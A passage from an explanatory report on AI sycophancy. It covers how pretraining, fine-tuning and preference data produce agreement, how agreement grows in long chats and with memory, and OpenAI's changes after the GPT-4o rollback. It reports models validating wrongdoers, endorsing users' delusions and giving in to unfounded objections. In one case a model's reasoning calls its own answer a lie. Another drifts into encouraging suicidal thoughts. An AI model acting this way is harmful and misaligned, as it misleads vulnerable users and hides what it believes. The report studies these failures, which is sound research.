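
ELEPHANT's separate scores are more relevant to people in distress than its average. The test includes 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. One score counts replies that validate the user's emotions. Another, called framing, counts replies that accept the question's assumptions. If someone asks how to get back at colleagues who are plotting against him, a list of tactics accepts the framing, even if it expresses no sympathy.

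| Source of advice | Emotional validation: base | After SFT | After preference training | Framing accepted: base | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 22% | 80% | 76% | 80% | 91% | 94% |
| OLMo 3 | 26% | 84% | 90% | 86% | 90% | 81% |
| Tülu 3 | 30% | 65% | 61% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| People | 19% | | | 63% | | |

Emotional validation rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three model families, to more than three times the human level. But the base models already accepted the user's framing in 80–86% of their replies. People did so 63% of the time, which suggests that accepting the framing is partly a normal way to answer a question.

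Many of the base models' replies were incoherent, and incoherent replies rarely validate emotions. Among coherent replies, the base models validated emotions 37–47% of the time and accepted the framing 91–94% of the time. This makes the increase in validation smaller, though still large, and the evidence that acceptance of framing comes from pretraining even stronger.

The validation score also counts sympathy that a user deserves. A more demanding test uses 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all from cases where readers had decided that they were. The base models validated 5–10% of these posters, close to the human figure of 7%. After SFT, the models validated 56–74%. Preference training then lowered the rate somewhat in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but raised it from 74% to 88% in OLMo 3. It also reduced how often OLMo 3 accepted the posters' framing,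 from 88% to 71%. Preference training can therefore make a model both warmer and more willing to question a user's story.

OpenAI's rule for a user with a delusion is to affirm the emotion but not the belief. The base models did nearly the opposite, usually accepting the user's premise and offering less sympathy. SFT added sympathy but left most of the acceptance in place. For someone who thinks newscasters are reading their thoughts, this may be worse than acceptance alone, because warmth makes a reply that accepts the belief more comforting and probably more convincing. But the researchers did not test the models on users with delusions.

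They looked for training data that could have taught the behaviour. In each model's internal activations, they found a direction that separates agreement with a user from disagreement. Pushing the activations along this direction made replies clearly more sycophantic in two of the three models. They then measured how strongly each training example activated it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model family were all SFT datasets, and they tended to contain subjective material and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun".

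This is only a correlation. Preference training may also contribute, because in all three families the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones did.

### How far a claim moves a model

How often a model changes its answers depends on how strongly a claim moves it and how firmly it held the original answer. Yao and colleagues measured these separately in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and versions trained from it. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability of each option.

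The gap is the lead that the model's own answer has over the suggested one, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion takes away:

$$\text{gap} = \log \frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}$$

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

In an invented example, a base model answering a question with two options gives the right answer a probability of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. A user suggests the wrong answer, which multiplies the odds of that answer by 4. The odds become 3 to 4, so the model switches. A post-trained version starts at 95%, or 19 to 1, and the same suggestion leaves it at 19 to 4. Even if the suggestion moved the post-trained model twice as far as the base model on a log scale, multiplying the odds of the wrong answer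 by 16, the model would keep the right answer at 19 to 16.

Post-trained models favored their first-choice answer over their second by a margin about two to twenty times as large as their base models did, while their accuracy often barely changed. A model can therefore rarely change its answers just because it is confident, and that confidence also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

Every base model showed deference. For example, a claim from a professor moved the base models more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues found that in 196 of 200 such comparisons between sources or wordings, the difference had the same direction in the base model and its released descendant.

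Much of this effect had little to do with trust in the speaker. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, but it pushed models at least half as far as a professor's endorsement did. Deference to the user starts in pretraining, but post-training can make it much stronger. Compared with a bare mention of an option, the user's opinion multiplied the odds that the model would choose it by about 2.7 in base models and by 7 to 55 in the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The Llama-3.1 lineage changed little with post-training.

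### Giving in when the user objects

Yao and colleagues also let the models answer first and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The objection gave no argument or alternative answer. The test didn't work on one of the four base models, OLMo-2's, because it stopped answering with a letter. The other three mostly kept their correct answers, and they almost never gave up the fifth of those answers that they held most firmly.

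Every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base model. The released versions dropped over half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. The increase was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the rate peaked at that stage and preference training then reduced it, whereas in OLMo-2 it rose at every stage.

Models changed their answers more often when users named an alternative. Post-trained models changed their answers on 61–100% of the questions they had got right when "I think the answer is B" came after the model's answer, and on 12–52% when it came before the question. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers, but the released version of Qwen2.5 kept about three quarters of its own, so post-training doesn't have to make a model this compliant.

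### A preference stage that more than doubled capitulation

SFT isn't always the main source of capitulation. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 a thousand factual questions it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 different objections, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagreed. The model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after direct preference optimization (DPO), and the rate stayed about the same through the final stage.

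Users' approval had little to do with OLMo 3's tendency to capitulate. For about half of the preference data, its developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write the preferred answers and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected ones. The large model usually writes better answers, so nobody had to judge each pair. But it also capitulated 22.5 times as often as the small one.

DPO moves a model towards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. In these pairs, the most consistent difference is which model wrote the answer, so the trained model comes to resemble the large model. It apparently picks up the large model's response to objections along with its better writing. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, capitulation reached 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers counted as better, capitulation fell to 0.6%. Across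 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variation in the results.

The training examples looked harmless. Only 4% contained more than one exchange, and Blank and colleagues found none in which a chatbot gave in to a mistaken objection. The preferred answers agreed with the user about as often as the rejected ones (5.9% and 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was usually the rejected one. Removing the 60,000 examples that looked most responsible for capitulation did not reduce it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) similarly reports that AI judges and several refined detectors found hardly any sycophancy in the data. A developer could therefore inspect every example without discovering that training on them would make a model give in more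 often.

The preference-training recipe made a large difference. Tülu 3's developers drew its preference data from many models, and its capitulation fell slightly during preference training. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on answers from the two Qwen models, capitulation more than doubled.

### Which questions a model yields on

Average rates can also hide who is at risk. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracks 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 from pretraining. Its main test uses 240 short first-person stories, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then have the user disagree. Because models sometimes change their verdict without pressure, the researchers also test a neutral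 remark in place of the disagreement and count only the extra changes that disagreement causes.

Most lineages already yielded before post-training, though they began at different stages. In OLMo 3, the extra rate of changed verdicts jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just as the developers introduced instruction-style data late in pretraining. K2-Horizon, another open model, yielded from its first available checkpoint. In Apertus, a Swiss model, the rate stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. Between the base model and the released one, the rate typically rose or fell by about 11 points, depending on the lineage.

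The questions on which a model yielded were much less stable. Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict how far pressure would move a released model on each story. After accounting for the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, they measured how much of the remaining prediction error its reactions to pressure removed. For Tülu 3, the model's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of that error, while a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. Across the six models compared, the base removed at most 15%. SFT determined part of the pattern, and preference training usually determined most of the rest.

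Hermes 3 and Meta's own chat model both come from the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters, but they responded very differently to disagreement in the peanut story. When the user disagreed, the probability that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's model, it rose from 49% to 60%. A tester who knew only how Meta's model behaved would have badly underestimated the effect of disagreement on Hermes 3.

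### Why the studies seem to disagree

Two studies report very different results for the same two OLMo 3 checkpoints. Blank and colleagues found that capitulation rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, while *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports that the SycEval score rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

Differences between the tests probably explain most of this. Every SycEval rebuttal names an alternative answer, and some add made-up evidence, while Blank's objections name no alternative. SycEval also puts half of its rebuttals before the question, so it partly measures deference. OLMo 3 already yielded to most of these rebuttals after SFT, so a new weakness for "Are you sure?" would barely show in SycEval's results. Naming an alternative also helps explain why base models do so badly on SycEval even though Yao and colleagues found that they rarely give in. In Yao's test, the Llama-3.1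 base model switched about half of its answers once the user named an alternative.

Huang and Cai's stories allow only two verdicts, so any objection points to the other one. The model also has to defend a verdict that someone else wrote and that it may never have favoured. Both features make it easier for a base model to yield. Yao and colleagues likewise found that questions with two options were an exception to their result.

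The findings fit together fairly well. During pretraining, models learn to treat claims in their input as evidence and to accept the user's framing when answering questions. SFT adds most of the emotional validation and often makes models more willing to drop an answer when someone objects. Preference training can strengthen or weaken that willingness, depending on the data. Perez and Wei measured agreement with opinions stated in the prompt, which is deference, so it makes sense that they found it in base models.

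If OpenAI's base models really deferred less than others, as nostalgebraist's result suggests, then SFT is a likelier source of GPT-4o's agreeableness than pretraining. But those models were older than GPT-4o, and one opinion test is weak evidence of whether they would accept the framing of a request for advice.

### Imitation in pretraining and in fine-tuning

In pretraining, models mostly imitate human writing. The ELEPHANT comparison shows that people who answer a request for advice usually accept its premise, and a base model that continues such text will often do the same. To change this in pretraining, a developer has to change an enormous dataset and repeat the most expensive stage of training. OLMo 3's sudden change late in pretraining suggests that a smaller amount of data, added at the right point, can also matter.

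SFT uses far fewer examples, and developers choose them. Wei and colleagues studied models with no preference training, so their results show the effect of SFT alone. The smallest PaLM model followed the user's opinion 26% more often after instruction tuning. Wei and colleagues suggest that the example tasks taught models to follow instructions without teaching them that a user's opinion is not an instruction. Additional fine-tuning on examples in which the truth of a claim didn't depend on the user's opinion then lowered agreement by 5–10%. This result is better causal evidence than a comparison of checkpoints, because the researchers chose the data.

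Human approval can still influence a model through SFT. *Don't Blame The Preferences* notes that many of the SFT examples for the three model families it studies were written by advanced AI models that had already gone through preference training. A new model could therefore pick up a manner that an older one had learned from ratings. The same could happen at OpenAI, whose SFT examples also come partly from existing models.

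Blank and colleagues provide some evidence that this can happen. When they fine-tuned OLMo 3 on only the preferred answers, without the rejected ones, capitulation still increased, though by less than half as much as with DPO. Imitating another model's ordinary-looking answers can therefore pass on part of its tendency to give in. By contrast, *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports that a public dataset of human preferences activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT data or the preference data did. The paper calls this check preliminary, and it does not cover chatbots that have already learned from ratings.

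There is good evidence that sycophancy usually appears by the end of SFT, but the paper's title is too strong, because preferences might have shaped the models whose answers the developers used for SFT.

### What a return to GG could change

These results are only a rough guide to GPT-4o. Most of the models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is probably far larger, though Yao and colleagues found that their results on push and firmness held for a few models of up to 72 billion. The tests last one or two exchanges, and many ask for a single letter or word. None involves a user with delusions, let alone one who has been talking to the same chatbot for weeks.

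But GG and HH probably shared a base model and many of their SFT examples. If GPT-4o developed like the open models, GG would still have accepted users' premises because of its pretraining and validated their emotions because of its SFT. It would have resembled the hypothetical model that agreed with false beliefs 60% of the time before reinforcement learning and still agreed often even after training with the old reward weights.

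The rollback could still have removed a great deal of sycophancy. When preference training made the open models more sycophantic, the increase was usually a few points, which a casual user might never notice. HH drew complaints within days, so something in the April update must have had a stronger effect than the typical preference stage in these studies. None of the studies tested a reward built from users' clicks.

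GG and HH may also have failed with different users. Huang and Cai tried to identify the 20% of stories on which a large version of Tülu 3 was most sensitive to pressure. A list based on the model's own previous training stage was 90% correct, while one based on a different model with the same base was only 50% correct. GG and HH were probably more alike than those two models, especially if OpenAI trained HH from GG. But prompts that exposed HH's worst behaviour could still miss some of GG's, so OpenAI would have needed to look for GG's failures separately.

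## Agreement that grows with long conversations and memory

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges." It said they can be less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. Its only example was a suicidal user whom ChatGPT refers to a hotline at first but later gives an unsafe answer.

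OpenAI's concession was about safeguards, and it did not extend it to sycophancy, which it listed separately among the problems it was working on. It gave no figures and did not explain the cause. It described the problem in the present tense after GPT-5 had become the default model, so it evidently didn't think the problem was limited to GPT-4o. The company promised stronger protections for long conversations and research into protections that carry over between chats. According to The Decoder, it later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer conversations, though OpenAI still says recognising risks that only become clear over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

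Whatever weakens a model's safeguards over a long chat could also make it more sycophantic. Several causes are possible, and they need different fixes.

### How a conversation could change a model

The simplest possible explanation is that the model continues the pattern of its earlier replies. Suppose ChatGPT calls a user's theory promising in its second reply, and the user builds on the praise. The third reply then continues a conversation in which both sides already take the theory seriously. By the twentieth reply, an objection would be inconsistent with the conversation so far, even if the model would have objected to the same theory in a new chat.

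Training may also have covered too few long conversations. A model learns to refuse or disagree in situations like the ones it trained on. If nearly all of those were one or two exchanges long, it has had little training in disagreeing after 200 friendly messages. OpenAI hasn't said how long its training conversations are, so for ChatGPT this is a guess. The explanation does fit OLMo 3, where Blank and colleagues found that only 4% of preference examples had more than one exchange.

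Memory can affect even the first reply of a new chat. If ChatGPT has stored a note that the user has discovered a new branch of mathematics, the model has information about the user's beliefs before the user types anything. An instruction to personalise its answers can then lead it to use the note.

The remaining possible explanation is that the model gradually stops playing the assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), including researchers from Anthropic, looked for this inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same 240 questions as each of up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They recorded the model's average internal activations for every character, and again when it answered as itself, the assistant. They then subtracted the characters' average from the assistant's to get a direction they call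 the Assistant Axis.

In all three models, this direction closely matched the main way the characters differed. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, bards and ghosts were at the other, and the default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. When the researchers pushed a model's activations away from the assistant, the model became more likely to take on other identities. When they pushed further, it often began to speak in a mystical, theatrical style.

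Ordinary conversations can move a model along the same axis. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to the assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis reduced such harmful replies, which is good evidence that the drift contributed to them.

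Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to its assistant character. They found nearly the same main directions in the base version of one of their models, so the other characters probably come from pretraining. In their account, the subject of a conversation matters at least as much as its length, because a long coding session need not cause drift. However, a model that leaves the assistant character need not become sycophantic, since it could just as well drift into a character who argues.

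### From five turns to twenty-five

Tests with several rounds of pressure measure sycophancy more directly. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 500 conversations of five turns each. In some, the model had to defend an assigned side in a debate while the user kept disagreeing. In others, the user's question contained a stereotype or a false factual assumption, which the user then defended with anecdotes, appeals to what other people think and similar arguments.

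The main score is roughly the number of turns a model holds its position before giving in. GPT-4o averaged 4.67 in debates, 2.92 on false assumptions and 1.23 on stereotypes. An instruction not to be sycophantic raised the stereotype score to 2.97, but the false-assumption score only to 3.31. OpenAI's April instruction against flattery was worded differently, but these results give some idea of what it could have done over several turns.

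*FIGS* (2026), which introduces a competing test, criticises this one for judging each reply in isolation. The score therefore misses a model that becomes steadily more accommodating without ever changing sides. The simulated user also never offers a valid reason to change position, so a model that would never change its mind scores as well as one that would do so only for a good reason.

Five turns is also far shorter than the conversations of the people who came to harm. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the false-assumption and stereotype tests to 25 turns. A second language model played a user certain of a mistaken belief. It read each reply, chose one of 24 tactics and wrote a new one-sentence challenge. The conversation ended early if the tested model collapsed, which meant stating the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. Hedging and partial concessions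 didn't count as collapse.

The post-trained models collapsed in 0–57% of conversations within five turns and in 20–97% within 25 turns, depending on the model and the type of question. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, never endorsed a stereotype in the first five turns but had done so in 20% of conversations by the end, which a five-turn test would have missed.

Still, these totals can't show that a model gets weaker as a conversation goes on, because a cumulative rate can only go up. Even a model with a constant 10% chance of giving in at each turn would have collapsed in 41% of conversations by turn 5 and 93% by turn 25. A more informative measure is how many of the conversations in which a model was still holding out collapsed in the next few turns. The table shows this for the questions with false assumptions, leaving out those the model never answered correctly.

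| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |

Only Gemini clearly became easier to sway after turn 5, and by turn 11 there were just seven conversations in which it had not yet given in. The other models stayed about level at first and then mostly became harder to sway. This doesn't rule out drift toward agreement, because the conversations that last longest are the ones in which the model was firmest to begin with. A model could become easier to sway within each conversation even as average resistance rose among the conversations that remained.

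Some of the other results don't fit well with slow erosion. The judge scored the firmness of every reply, but a drop in that score did not reliably predict a later collapse, and models sometimes recovered. In models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues could check. DeepSeek, for example, maintained for several turns that traffic lights detect cars electromagnetically, then agreed at turn 12 that they use weight sensors. Its reasoning described this answer as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the note did not appear in the reply.

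The kind of pressure mattered. The model's position weakened on 44% of turns when the simulated user appealed to emotion, compared with 20–26% for other approaches. DeepSeek collapsed in 20% of conversations by turn 5 with fixed scripts taken from Hong and colleagues, and in 50% with a user who adapted to its replies.

Neither test closely resembles a delusional conversation. The simulated user and the model start out disagreeing, and the user has to keep pressing until the model gives in. ChatGPT helped build Allan Brooks's belief and reassured him when he had doubts, so he didn't have to argue it into agreeing.

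### The chat logs of 19 users

The best evidence on conversations of that kind comes from people who had them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs were provided by these people or their families, many of whom came through a support group. Where the model is known, about 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, though the study doesn't distinguish between its versions.

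The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. To check its accuracy, they labelled a sample of 560 items themselves. Gemini matched the human majority 78% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters.

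On average across users, 65% of the chatbot's messages contained positive affirmation, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. For all forms of sycophancy combined, the paper reports "more than 70%" in one place and "more than 80%" in another.

The combined share is probably too high because it includes summaries of what the user has just written, which aren't necessarily sycophantic. Gemini also applied the code for grand significance too often, since a majority of the human raters accepted only 4 of the 13 cases in the sample. They accepted 15 of the 18 cases of positive affirmation, so the 65% figure is more reliable, although some of that affirmation was surely deserved. More worryingly, the chatbots endorsed a delusion in about 29% of their messages.

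Moore and colleagues estimated how much longer a conversation continued after each type of message they coded, allowing for how far through the chat the message appeared. After an expression of romantic interest from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was over 50% longer. Such replies may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to invite them. The study did not test whether validation became more common as a conversation went on.

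Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same group to study how one message affects the next. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model of how such messages influence later ones. For the chatbot's side, it has this form:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_u z_u + \beta_c z_c$$

Here *p* is the probability that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion, and α is the baseline. The terms $z_u$ and $z_c$ are the accumulated influence of earlier delusional messages from the user and the chatbot, respectively. Each new delusional message adds to its sender's total, which then fades from turn to turn. The β values set how strongly each total affects the next message. A similar equation describes the user's messages.

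| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect shrank by more than three quarters with each turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker effect at first, but it shrank by only about a quarter per turn, so the effects built up. On average, their accumulated influence was 1.09, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional reply. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has set it in motion.

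This would be expected if the model were continuing a pattern, and it suggests that agreement with the user is only part of the problem. A model that has learned not to defer to users could still follow its own previous replies.

But the study is observational, and an experiment that sustained people's delusions would be unethical. Its statistical model includes a separate baseline for each user but not for each conversation. Someone might have a hundred ordinary chats about cooking and one about a conscious machine. Delusional replies would then cluster in that one chat, and some of the clustering could look like the chatbot influencing itself. The study also covers only 19 people, all of whom had a bad experience, so it is hard to say how far the pattern applies to anyone else.

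### Separating length from personal content

Long conversations usually contain a lot of personal information, so an increase in agreement could come from either the length or the information. Two experiments try to separate the two effects by putting different material before the same question.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues asked 38 US students to use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students averaged 90 queries each, all in one continuous conversation. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong.

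Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a short profile summarizing that conversation, as a memory feature would. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
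| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile increased agreement far more than the full conversation it was based on. The researchers supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for some of that effect. ChatGPT's memory may work similarly, but the experiment can't show whether the facts in the profile or the instruction had the larger effect.

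Jain and colleagues also tried unrelated ChatGPT-written conversations of the same length, about facts and writing tasks. These raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama, which suggests that length has some effect of its own. The Llama result is less reliable because the model produced nonsense in more than half of these contexts, which the researchers had to exclude.

The personalisation experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is larger and separates the possible causes more carefully. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people and gave them to 14 models. Each message contained a claim that a model might wrongly endorse. Before each message, the models received a profile of that person, a profile of someone else, a long conversation, some combination of these, or nothing. The long conversations had about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), roughly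 the length of a short book.

Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the increase apparently depends on having relevant information about the user.

Inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 points after 32,000 tokens of questions and answers about mathematics, science and coding, but rose by 1.70 to 2.55 points after a personal conversation of the same length with no profile, even when the conversation belonged to another person. Long text can also weaken the effect of personal information. When the technical text came between the profile and the message, agreement was 2.42 points above the baseline, about a third of the increase from the profile alone.

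The two experiments got different results for generic text, perhaps because they used different kinds of text. ChatGPT wrote the conversations that Jain and colleagues used, and its obliging manner may have influenced the models in a way that technical questions and answers would not. But in both experiments, personal information had a larger effect on most models than length did.

Neither experiment tests how a model responds as its own agreeing replies accumulate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the whole context in advance and scored one reply. In Jain's experiment, GPT 4.1 Mini had written the chatbot's side of the students' conversations, so the other four models were given another model's replies.

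### Growing agreement or accumulating harm?

Long conversations might do more damage simply because they contain more validation, even if the chatbot validates people at the same rate throughout. At the 65% rate in Moore's logs, seven replies would contain four or five affirmations, and 1,000 replies would contain 650. Someone who has read 650 affirmations of a false belief could be much worse off than someone who has read five.

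Several results support this. With no context, the models in Jain's test already sided with people who were in the wrong 30–73% of the time. In Hong's test, GPT-4o usually gave way to stereotypes almost immediately. The wording of a single message could also matter more than any profile. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. That 20-point gap appeared with no earlier conversation and is about three times the average effect of a matching profile.

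But a constant rate can't be the whole explanation, because the same models answered the same questions differently when they had personal information. GPT-5.6 Terra resisted every stereotype for five turns, then gave in to some of them. The best-behaved model in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues agreed inappropriately just 0.18% of the time without context, so if such a model goes badly wrong in a long chat, the conversation must have contributed.

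How much each explanation matters therefore depends on the model. GPT-4o was agreeable in short tests, so many of its users probably met validation early, and their disclosures and the chatbot's previous replies then made it worse. For a model that rarely agrees at first, drift during the conversation matters more. In either case, length alone looks like a weak cause, since a long conversation about a subject like tax law may involve few personal disclosures.

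A better test would replay a real transcript and insert the same message after 5, 50 and 500 exchanges, always using the same version of the model. If the replies became more agreeable, the tester could replace the model's earlier messages with neutral ones and run the test again. If the replies then became less agreeable, the change would have to come from removing the model's earlier agreement. Mehta and colleagues recommend replaying authentic conversations in evaluations, and OpenAI could do this with both GG and HH.

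### What a rollback can do

None of these studies compares a model before and after a rollback, but their findings suggest that the clearest benefit of a rollback is at the start of a conversation. For example, if HH endorsed a far-fetched idea in its first reply 40% of the time and GG did so 20% of the time (both figures are invented), rolling back from HH to GG would halve the number of new chats that begin with an endorsement. Later replies would then have less agreement to build on, regardless of why agreement persists.

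The rollback would do much less for someone in the middle of a conversation than for someone starting a new one. If a user returned to a chat from the last weekend of April, the restored model would have treated the updated model's enthusiastic replies as its own. If Mehta and colleagues are right about how strongly a chatbot follows its own earlier messages, it may have carried on much as before. A warning at the top of the chat, or a new chat, could have helped more than the rollback.

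If GG's safety training included few long conversations, restoring GG would not have fixed that, and OpenAI would have needed new training examples in which a model disagrees late in a friendly chat. It is unclear which version stayed in the assistant character better. HH's eagerness may have made it easier to draw into other roles, or it may have affected only its tone. Limiting a model's activations, as Lu and colleagues did, requires no retraining and could in principle work with either version, but they tried it only on open models.

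When a model uses memory, replacing it can help if the new model is less sensitive to personal information. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 4.6 Opus differ greatly in this sensitivity, but GG and HH were closely related models. The stored notes are easier to fix. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising user profiles differently, or leaving them out when a question calls for factual correction. OpenAI could also have reviewed or deleted the notes HH had saved.

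## Changing the reward signals from GPT-5 onwards

When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Over the next year and a half, it changed much more than that.

### From clicks to long-term usefulness

OpenAI first reported its progress publicly in August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" since the rollback, and that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness instead of measuring only whether people liked an answer in the moment. It didn't explain how its use of feedback had changed. It might have dropped the reward built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, given it less weight or corrected it for bias, and each of these changes would affect a model differently.

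OpenAI also wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. But it still looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That measure had favoured HH in April. Slingshot's simulated users were also more likely to return when its mental-health chatbot was rewarded only for their agreement, so tracking return visits offers little protection against sycophancy.

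In the same post, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also planned to have ChatGPT help users think through questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" instead of answering them directly. More than 90 physicians had helped write criteria for grading complex multi-turn conversations.

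### A score for sycophancy

Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5 with a more specific remedy for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, explains that OpenAI had the model respond to conversations representative of real use, scored each response for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. OpenAI conceded that system prompts, though easy to change, affect a model's output less than post-training does.

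The card reports two kinds of test. In the offline test, models respond to a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could elicit a bad response. In the live test, OpenAI randomly sampled responses from early A/B tests and estimated how common sycophancy was.

| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Live sycophancy compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | baseline |
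| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | not reported |

These match the figures on Wizwand, which multiplies the offline scores by 100. The card describes the baseline as "the most recent GPT-4o model", so it was the restored version or a successor, not HH. People were therefore still getting three to four times as much sycophancy from GPT-4o as from GPT-5, even after the rollback and the prompt change.

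OpenAI doesn't define the units of the offline score, so 0.145 may not mean that 14.5% of responses were sycophantic. The live figures are relative, so a 69% fall could be from 10% to 3.1% or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the grader used in the tests was the one that supplied the reward. If it was, the tests may overstate the improvement, because GPT-5 was trained to score well with that grader. GPT-5 was also a new model, so other changes to its training could account for part of the improvement.

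*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots, tested ChatGPT through the ordinary chat interface and also found less sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. The updated models still showed substantial levels of such behaviour. The audit also found large differences between the chat interface and the API, which developers and most automated tests use, so a good score on an API test may not carry over to the product that people use.

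### Can a penalty remove agreement learned earlier?

A sycophancy score takes effect late in training, after the model has learned by imitation to agree with users. Whether the score can undo this depends mainly on how strongly it penalizes sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues, who analysed how training amplifies a bias towards agreement, also worked out the smallest correction that would stop the amplification. As before, *A* is 1 when an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 when it corrects it. The corrected reward subtracts a penalty λ from endorsing answers:

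$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda^{*} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

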